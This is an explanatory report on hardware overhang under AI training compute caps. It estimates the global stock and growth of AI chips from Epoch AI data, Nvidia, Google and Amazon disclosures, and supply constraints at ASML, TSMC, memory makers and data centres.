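# Hardware overhang and chip production: how fast training compute could grow under a cap

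## Training caps, chip supply and the meaning of hardware overhang

Hardware overhang is the factor by which AI developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training run, using existing chips, if the rules allowed it. The idea comes up mostly in debates about compute caps, which limit how much computation any training run may use. The limit may be fixed or rise on a schedule. Because a cap restricts training runs but not chip production, the world's stock of AI chips can grow for years while the largest legal run grows slowly or not at all. When the cap ends or someone breaks it, the next run could be many times larger than the one before. Working out how many times larger requires several estimates, starting with the number of chips.

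### Training compute and what a cap forbids

Current AI models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step until the network does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. In mid-2026, the largest training run on record at Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

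This work is done on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built to carry out huge numbers of operations in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations it can do per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, the total number of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the speed of an Nvidia H100, released in 2022, as roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a thousand H100s have a combined peak speed of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed a run achieves is its utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, a thousand H100s perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, and a hundred would take 300 days to reach the same total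 at the same utilisation.

Developers keep raising training compute because doing so has reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the general performance of large language models improves predictably with more compute. The training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. More chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips all contributed.

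Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP both this year and next, but with methods three times as efficient next year, triples its effective compute without exceeding the cap. A cap would also do little to stop such gains. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half could have been developed even if developers had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

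Barnett also distinguishes two kinds of restriction that people tend to confuse. A FLOP cap limits the number of operations. In Barnett's version, each developer gets a budget per period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month, which counters on the chips might enforce. A hardware cap limits the chips a developer may own and use; a limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would allow five H100s. In most discussions of overhang, the compute cap is a FLOP cap on each training run. It forbids very large runs but allows any number of smaller ones, as well as experiments and the use of finished models, and it doesn't limit how many chips a company may buy. A hardware cap would prevent a developer from accumulating chips, though others could still accumulate them.

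### Why chip production continues under a cap

AI chips are used to run models as well as train them. Running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference, and it occupies chips for as long as customers keep using the model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, for all purposes. A rule that stopped the largest training runs at these companies would therefore have affected a fairly small part of chip demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for inference, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), is rising much faster than the capacity to supply it.

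Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a supply chain with a small number of companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of them except Huawei's, which go through a separate chain. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one AI chip. Buyers want more chips than this chain can deliver, and HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Because other buyers are waiting, if one developer cancelled an order, the chips would probably go to the next buyer.

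In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, such research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The chips stay in the company's data centres, and the company could use them for training again later.

Gan (2026) models the effect economically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does, and at full speed the laboratory uses half of it for capability research. If the laboratory starts a year late, its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the same research path with one eighth of its compute. If it used half, as usual, it would have four times the research compute it would have had at the same stage without the delay. In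 Gan's scenario research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research would go twice as fast.

Gan's model takes the growth of compute as given, but a real cap could slow that growth. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) lists ways in which AI progress leads to more progress: better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and visible progress draws investors. A cap that held models back for years might slow chip orders by reducing revenue and investment. Chip production would continue, but perhaps at a lower rate than without the cap, so a forecaster who extends the old trend will tend to overestimate the overhang.

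### Three meanings of "overhang"

The word is older than the debate about caps, and writers have used it for quite different things.

Hardware overhang originally meant having more than enough computing power for an AI before the software was ready. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast by several well-known computer scientists that cheap computers would overtake the processing power of the brain, that software for human-level AI would follow within two decades, and that such AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. The paper asked what would happen if software were the bottleneck. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarised the answer. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest computer its makers can afford. Little computing power will be left for extra copies,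 and further growth will require more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers will already be more powerful than the AI needs. Its makers can run many copies, or much faster ones, as soon as the software works, so on this argument AI that arrives later will arrive more abruptly.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made the same point in a passage quoted in the blog post *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). Each year without the right algorithm, he argued, adds to the hardware that will be ready for it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware for many powerful systems already exists when someone develops the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives an example from outside AI. Between 1988 and 2003, a benchmark problem in production planning became about 43 million times faster to solve. Better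 hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. The older computers could have run those algorithms all along if anyone had known them.

More recently the term has come to mean hardware that developers already have the methods to use, but that a cap keeps out of large training runs. AI Impacts' essay on the cruxes defines an overhang by how much leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, mainly by scaling up training compute. It proposes measuring the overhang in factors of ten of training compute. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the author's friends gave differing answers when asked what the term meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects that meaning because very little hardware would be enough with good enough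 methods. It says the best standard definition is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

"Hardware overhang" can also mean the gap between the many chips needed to train a model and the few needed to run it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' essay guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 GPUs to train and could run on about eight. The gap widens as models grow. Training compute depends on the size of the model times the amount of data, and developers usually increase both together, so a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only about three times as much to run. Once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies of the model. AI Impacts replied that this use of the term has become less common but that the mismatch deserves notice, because a single training run could create a capability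 nobody had before and let anyone with the model's weights use it on a large scale.

All three can be present at once, but they call for different remedies. Raising a cap gradually rather than all at once softens the jump in training compute, but it does nothing about a sudden discovery in algorithms and doesn't change how many copies a given stock of chips can run. From here on, "hardware overhang" means only the factor by which developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training run with existing chips if the cap were removed. If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and existing chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the overhang is a factor of 30.

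Some overhang exists even without a cap, because developers have many uses for their chips and never put all of them into one run. At any time, they could do a larger run than the largest so far. The effect of a cap is only the overhang it adds, so an estimate that compares all the world's chips with the capped run overstates that effect.

### Sales, stock and rates of growth

Because chips differ in speed, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of an H100's. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates Amazon's Trainium2 at about two thirds of an H100, so 1.5 million of them make about a million H100-equivalents. Speeds must be compared at the same numerical precision. This rating uses 8-bit operations, while Barnett's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100 is for 16-bit operations, which run at roughly half the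 speed.

Sales are the computing power of the chips delivered in a given period. The stock is the computing power of all chips delivered so far that still work. Suppose that sales in three successive years are 1, 2.5 and 6.25 million H100-equivalents and that no chips wear out, so the stock reaches 9.75 million. If the factories then stop expanding and sell another 6.25 million in the fourth year, sales growth is zero, but the stock rises by 64 percent, to 16 million. With the same sales in the fifth year, it rises by another 39 percent. A freeze on production capacity therefore slows the growth of the stock only gradually, and a forecast that uses sales growth as a measure of stock growth can be far too high or too low when the trend changes.

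Sources report growth in three ways: as a yearly multiple, as a doubling time, and in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or OOM per year. The conversions are:

OOM per year = log₁₀(yearly multiple)

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 ÷ (OOM per year)

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.398, so sales grow by about 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. A doubling is 0.301 OOM, the base-10 logarithm of 2, so it takes 0.301/0.398 of a year, or just over nine months.

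| Yearly multiple | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.20 | 18 months |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6 months |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

A multiple of 1.58 is growth of 58 percent, and a multiple of 2.5 is growth of 150 percent. Growth over several years is easier to calculate in OOMs because they are added rather than multiplied. Three years at 0.40 OOM per year make 1.2 OOM, a factor of about 16.

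### The chain of estimates

An estimate of the overhang under a cap has six links, and each of them bears on a decision that somebody has to make.

| Estimate | What goes into it | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Yearly output in H100-equivalents, and the steps that hold it back | Whether to limit manufacture too, and at what quantity |
| Chips installed | Deliveries, less chips that await buildings or power, less retired chips | When inspectors need to have chips and sites on a register |
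| Share usable for one run | Who owns the chips, where they stand, how fast their links are, how many serve customers | Whether to limit the size of linked clusters as well |
| Cap level | The starting amount and any yearly rise | Where to set the cap and how fast to raise it |
| Gap | The largest feasible run divided by the cap | Whether to end the cap at once or in steps |
| Speed of catching up | The time needed to reassign chips and to make a much larger run work | How much warning governments and safety testers would get |

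Suppose that on the day a cap takes effect, the installed chips can support a run exactly at the cap. Over three years, the installed stock grows by 1.2 OOM. Serving customers takes up more of the chips, so the share available for one run halves, which subtracts 0.3 OOM. The cap rises by 0.2 OOM per year, as one proposal suggests, which subtracts another 0.6 OOM. The remaining gap is 0.3 OOM, so developers would have enough chips for a run twice the size of the cap. With a fixed cap, the gap would be 0.9 OOM, a factor of eight. Both results depend on the guess that the usable share halves. That guess changes the gap by 0.3 OOM, which is as large as the whole gap under the rising cap, and outsiders know far less about the usable share than about chip sales.

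Not every chip sold can be used in a large training run. The AMD figures from You and colleagues count chips sold, some of which, they warn, may not yet be at work in a data centre. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and chips without power sit in warehouses. Old chips also drop out of the largest runs before they stop working. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. *Taboo “compute overhang”* argues that the relevant quantity is how much hardware a developer could use if it wanted to, and that the global supply is a poor guide to that. Governments could also make it hard to join a large stock of chips into one machine. One mechanism that Sastry and colleagues discuss is to enforce a cap through physical limits on the networking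 between chips.

How much a given gap matters depends on how the cap ends. As AI Impacts' essay points out, if a cap is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers would do without it makes no difference. The danger is a sudden end, which the essay says could come from an expiry date that passes without renewal, a court ruling, or a repeal after a rival state's breakthrough. Even then, researchers disagree about whether developers would jump to where they would have been without the cap or resume growth at the old rate from where they stopped.

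## Measuring how fast the supply of AI chips has grown

Chip designers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so anyone estimating the overhang must first estimate the supply. The most complete public estimate is Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia's chips provide about two thirds of the world's AI computing power, so the total depends mainly on the Nvidia count.

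### From Nvidia's revenue to H100-equivalents

Each quarter, Nvidia reports its data centre division's revenue from "compute", which covers AI chips and the equipment around them but not networking. This revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia told investors. About 13 percent that year came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China. The first chips of a new generation, Blackwell, brought in about $11 billion, and nearly all the rest came from the H100 and the closely related H200.

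Dividing each amount by an average price gives the number of chips. Nvidia doesn't publish prices either, so Epoch AI sets a range for each model from press reports, analysts' estimates and production costs. For the H100 and H200 in 2024 the range was $25,000 to $32,000. The last step is to multiply each number of chips by the chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100. With inputs from the middle of each range, the calculation for the year looks like this:

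| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75 billion | $28,200 | 2.7 million | 1 | 2.7 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million | about 2.5 | 0.74 million |

The total is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Price is the least certain input, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so some of the revenue pays for other components. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this. Nvidia would have sold 2.3 million H100s and H200s at $32,000 each, or 3.0 million at $25,000. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates sales of 550,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 percent interval from 467,000 to 647,000. Intervals for other makers' chips are mostly wider, at about a factor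 of 1.5 in either direction.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that allow a rare check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million Blackwells by the end of October. (Huang's own figure was 6 million Blackwells, which counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Although it overcounted Hoppers, its total in H100-equivalents was about 7 percent too low, because it undercounted Blackwells and each Blackwell is worth more H100-equivalents than a Hopper.

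The Hopper part of this check is weaker than it looks, because the totals agree partly as a result of Epoch AI adjusting its estimate to fit Nvidia's disclosure. In January 2026, Epoch AI explains, it fixed a bug that had made its prices too high, found that the corrected chip count exceeded Nvidia's figure, and then raised its price assumptions. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which at that price would mean 5 million chips. The Blackwell total is a fairer test, and there the model's estimate was 15 percent too low.

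### The other makers

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, but it buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion in AI revenue for 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly 65 percent of that revenue to custom AI chips and about 90 percent of the custom-chip revenue to Google, which gives about $12 billion. It estimates the price of a chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. For a TPU v6e, which costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, the estimated price is about $4,100.

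The result depends heavily on which TPU models Epoch AI thinks Google was buying in each quarter. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume that Google had switched to new models sooner. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their estimated total computing power rose by 36 percent.

The Amazon count had the largest error. Epoch AI originally estimated that about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips had been delivered by the end of 2025, with 2 to 3 million as the plausible range. It had estimated the number of chips at two large Amazon sites, partly from satellite images, and then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. In its data table, it noted that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The original estimate was 1.8 times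 the disclosed figure. But a Trainium2 counts as only two thirds of an H100, so the correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, about 4 percent of the world total.

Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates to put Huawei's 2025 supply at about 800,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely within China. Using the lower figure would greatly reduce an estimate of China's supply, but would reduce the world total by only about 2 percent.

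Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these add up to less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. One reason to believe this is that large chip makers need a lot of scarce components, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent, by value, of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the main kind of advanced packaging in 2025. This argument is partly circular, because the estimate of what the four companies used depends on how many chips they sold.

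The same components provide a better test of whether the count is too high. Epoch AI calculates how much memory and packaging its estimated chip sales would have required and compares those amounts with outside estimates of supply, as described in its *AI chip components documentation*. For 2025, it puts the chance that the chips would have required more than the world produced at about 5 percent for memory and close to zero for packaging. A large overcount for the year as a whole is therefore unlikely, though the quarterly comparisons are less reliable.

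### How many chips exist

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but its Nvidia data ran only to October 2025. With later sales included, Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Chipmakers sold more than 10 million of those in 2025.

Epoch AI also puts the number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million. This is close to the total in H100-equivalents only because faster and slower chips happened to balance out. Nvidia had about half of the physical chips and two thirds of the computing power, so its average chip was equivalent to about 1.3 H100s, and the average chip from other companies to about 0.7. The difference between the two totals will grow as newer chips replace older ones.

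Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, so not all of these were operating. Allowing one quarter for installation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. The one-quarter delay is an assumption, and because sales are growing so fast, each extra quarter removes about another fifth of the total. On the day a cap ends, developers can use only the chips already installed, but six months later they may have installed most of the rest, so the right figure depends on how long after the cap compute is being estimated.

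Epoch AI doesn't subtract broken or retired chips from its total, but this makes little difference for now. The quarterly rows in its January 2026 data show sales of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023 combined. If none of those chips were still in use, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8 percent smaller. Retirements would matter much more if sales stopped growing, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the stock.

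The figure of 20 million is now nearly a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, about 5.3 million were operating at the start, and owners installed about 10.7 million during the year. If owners installed 2.5 times as many in 2026, they would add about 27 million, and the operating stock would reach about 43 million by the end of the year.

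A second calculation gives a similar answer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to autumn 2026. If that refers to all existing chips, the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by about October 2025 had grown to 39 million a year later. Chips sold by October should be operating by December, so the two calculations cover nearly the same chips. About 40 million H100-equivalents is a reasonable working figure for late 2026, though it could easily be a quarter too high or too low.

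### Why the published growth rates differ

Since early 2025 Epoch AI has published several growth rates for the supply of AI chips, and they seem to disagree:

| Published | Chips covered | Period | What grew | Yearly multiple | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Nvidia only | Since 2019 | Installed stock | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| January 2026 | All major makers | Since 2022 | Quarterly sales | 3.3 | 0.52 |
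| October 2026 | All major makers | 2023 | Quarterly sales | About 6 | 0.78 |
| October 2026 | All major makers | Since 2024 | Quarterly sales | 2.5 | 0.40 |

The estimate from early 2025 covers one company and includes several years before ChatGPT, when demand for AI chips was much smaller. It also measures the stock, whereas the later estimates measure sales. Epoch AI fitted the trend in its January 2026 estimate to the computing power sold in each quarter, according to the method Emberson quotes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. However, Epoch AI describes the estimate as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock.

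The January and October 2026 estimates are consistent, because the January figure is an average over one exceptional year and two slower ones. If sales grew by a factor of 6 in one year and 2.5 in each of the next two, they grew by a factor of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5 over the three years. That is an average of about 3.3 per year, the cube root of 37.5.

Nvidia's quarterly sales show the change. They rose only from 71,000 to 77,000 H100-equivalents between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, as sales of the old A100 fell and the H100 was starting to arrive. They reached 343,000 in the third quarter of 2023, 4.6 times the figure a year earlier, and 832,000 in the third quarter of 2024, a further 2.4-fold increase. A trend line that starts in 2022 therefore starts in a lull just before the biggest surge on record, which makes average growth look high, while one that starts in 2024 leaves the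 surge out.

Starting in 2022 is also a problem because Epoch AI's coverage grew along with the market. Its figures for Google begin at the end of 2022, and those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. In the January 2026 data, total sales rise by 73 percent between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, while combined sales by Nvidia and Google rise by 30 percent. Most of the jump comes from makers that were already selling chips in 2023 but weren't yet in the database, so a trend fitted to the whole table should account for their late addition.

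Growth of 2.5 times a year is a better starting point for estimating an overhang than 3.3. Epoch AI links the surge of 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to the arrival of the H100, and a repeat would need a comparable event. After three years, sales would be 2.3 times as high at the faster rate as at the slower one. That difference is 0.36 OOM, more than the 0.3 OOM gap in the earlier example with a rising cap.

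Even 2.5 could be wrong for the coming years. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change wasn't statistically significant and may reflect another lull between chip generations. By the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Google's purchases grew very quickly at about the same time, as Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. A growth rate calculated over one or two quarters mostly reflects where each maker is in its product cycle.

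Turning a sales rate into a stock rate takes one more step. The yearly growth of the stock is

stock multiple = 1 + (chips added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

In 2025 owners added 10.7 million H100-equivalents to an existing stock of 5.3 million, so the stock grew 3 times, while annual installations grew only 2.7 times. The stock grew faster because sales had risen so quickly that the existing stock was small compared with new deliveries. If installations grow 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow about 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, and its annual growth will then approach 2.5 times. Applying the threefold growth of 2025 to both years would overestimate the stock at the end of 2027 by about a third.

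### Spending and better chips

The computing power sold each year equals spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. If total computing power sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending must grow by a factor of 2.5/1.49, or about 1.68. Of the 0.40 orders of magnitude of yearly growth, 0.23 comes from more spending and 0.17 from better performance per dollar. The split is approximate because the two trends start in different years.

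The surge of 2023 came mostly from higher spending. Nvidia's compute revenue rose 3.4 times in the fiscal year that began in February 2023, and another 2.6 times in the year after. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over most new spending, because a Blackwell cost about $15,000 per H100-equivalent and a Hopper about $28,000, as the table of Nvidia's sales shows. The figure of 49 percent a year therefore averages a flat period and one large jump. It would be lower if the period ended just before a new generation, and higher if it ended just after one.

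Performance per dollar has improved more slowly over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32 percent a year. Some comparisons give a higher rate. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100, released in 2016, which is a gain of about 60 percent a year. Part of the gain over the past decade came from doing arithmetic with fewer bits, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and there is little room to go lower. If growth in performance per dollar returned to 32 percent a year, buyers would have to raise their spending by 89 percent a year, rather than 68 percent, for the computing power sold to keep growing 2.5 times a year.

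The supply of computing power also grows because chips get faster, not only because more of them ship. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21 percent faster than in the quarter before. A regulator who counted only chips would have missed this increase in speed, and such increases would add up to a large amount over several years.

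### Peak speed and useful speed

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because chips with the same peak speed can differ greatly in practice. For example, the H200 counts as one H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80. The extra memory makes it more useful for many tasks, and buyers pay more for it.

The effect is large when chips run models rather than train them. To produce each piece of text, a chip must read much of the model from memory, and a large model needs several chips that constantly exchange data, so a processor can spend much of its time waiting. Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduces an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6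 times.

For this use, the average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as productive in a year. Using 4.6 to estimate training capacity would be a mistake, because training handles large batches of data at once and depends more on arithmetic. But the productivity gain still affects the overhang indirectly, because developers could serve the same number of agents with a little over half as much raw computing power as a year earlier. That would leave more chips free for training unless demand grew enough to use them.

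## Forecasting how many AI chips can be made

Sales of AI computing power have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, but the trend alone can't show whether factories will have the machines, materials and electricity to sustain it. Analysts forecast supply by estimating how much each stage of production can deliver and taking the smallest figure. Companies have already made many of the decisions that will determine output in 2027 and 2028, because new machines take more than a year to arrive and new factories take longer. A training cap that began today would therefore probably have little effect on chip production in 2027.

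### From lithography machine to data centre

AI chip production starts with a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. It gave the same percentages for the older type of machine, which prints coarser layers, starting from about 130 a year.

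By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). He was looking for ways to go beyond the planned second 30 percent increase in capacity. Euronext reported that customers had already booked nearly all the EUV capacity through 2027. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML had begun building a second large campus in September.

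If ASML ships 30 percent more machines, wafer output could grow by more or less than 30 percent. Factories keep each machine for many years, so even constant shipments would raise total output, and ASML also sells upgrades that speed up existing machines. But newer chips need more lithography per wafer, and memory makers also buy the same machines. In an interview that the data site AllMind transcribed, Fouquet said he expected ASML's revenue from memory makers to rise 75 percent in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a new machine takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and that upgrading a factory takes about two years in all.

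TSMC uses these machines to make the wafers for nearly all AI chips outside China. When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether electricity would hold AI back, TSMC's managers replied that the main bottleneck was their own supply of wafers, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July they had raised the year's capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, as TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) shows. They planned to spend 70 to 80 percent of it on advanced manufacturing processes.

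TSMC names its processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and most current AI chips use the 5- and 3-nanometre families. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, gives production start dates for four new 3-nanometre factories. One in Tainan, Taiwan, should start in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, a second in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan by the end of 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, and it expects the yearly capacity of its 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027. The base is small, since 2-nanometre chips brought in only 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and some of them go into phones.

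Estimates of how long a new factory takes depend on what they include. Epoch AI allows four to five years to build a cutting-edge factory from scratch, including permits. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gives five to seven years, which includes developing a new process. A factory can be ready much sooner if it uses a proven process at an established location. TSMC announced the second Tainan factory in October 2026 and expects production to start 15 to 20 months later (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*), though TSMC may have begun preparing before the announcement. A forecaster who assumed five years for every new factory would have missed this supply.

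TSMC makes the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM output rose two- to threefold in 2024, according to Epoch AI's study from that year on whether AI training could keep growing to 2030, but much of the increase came from switching production lines away from ordinary memory. Switching lines is faster than building a factory, but there are only so many lines to switch. At the time, SK Hynix projected that HBM demand would grow 60 percent a year, and one analyst firm expected production volume to grow 45 percent a year until 2028. Memory makers now seem to be expanding quickly, judging by their orders for lithography machines, but their profits suggest that supply is still short. On the July call, Wei joked about envying one memory company's 86 percent gross margin.

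Epoch AI also estimates that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. Bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read its memory, and it rises with each new generation of HBM. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many stacks of memory factories can make, or to how fast chip production can grow.

TSMC's main process for advanced packaging could handle 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's 2024 study gives a projection of 33,000 to 35,000 for the end of 2024 and a planned increase of 60 percent a year through 2026. On that plan, capacity would now be about 87,000 wafers a month. Capacity still falls short of demand. Wei said in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. New packaging plants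 need trained staff and specialised equipment from many suppliers. The packages are also getting bigger. TSMC already makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing ones nine and 14 times as large. Fewer large packages fit on each packaging wafer, so the number of packages can grow more slowly than the number of wafers.

Finished chips go into servers, along with ordinary processors (CPUs) and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a company buying tens of thousands of AI chips waits about half a year for them. TSMC makes CPUs with the same advanced processes as AI chips, so they compete for wafers. AI agents have increased the demand for CPUs, and Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance wafers between the two.

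The last stage is a data centre with enough electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Sites that depend on the public grid can take much longer. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, new transmission lines take about ten years and the average wait to connect a new American power plant had reached five years, although developers could build gas and solar plants in under two. TSMC sends staff to check that American data centres are being built and will have power, so that its chips don't end up in storage, and in October it was satisfied with the results. That is some evidence that power isn't the tightest constraint yet, but both TSMC's checks and Epoch AI's data on the largest sites concern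 the best-funded builders.

### The slowest stage sets output

Each AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another:

chips per year = the smallest of (processors made, processors with enough memory, processors that can be packaged)

H100-equivalents per year = chips per year × average speed relative to an H100

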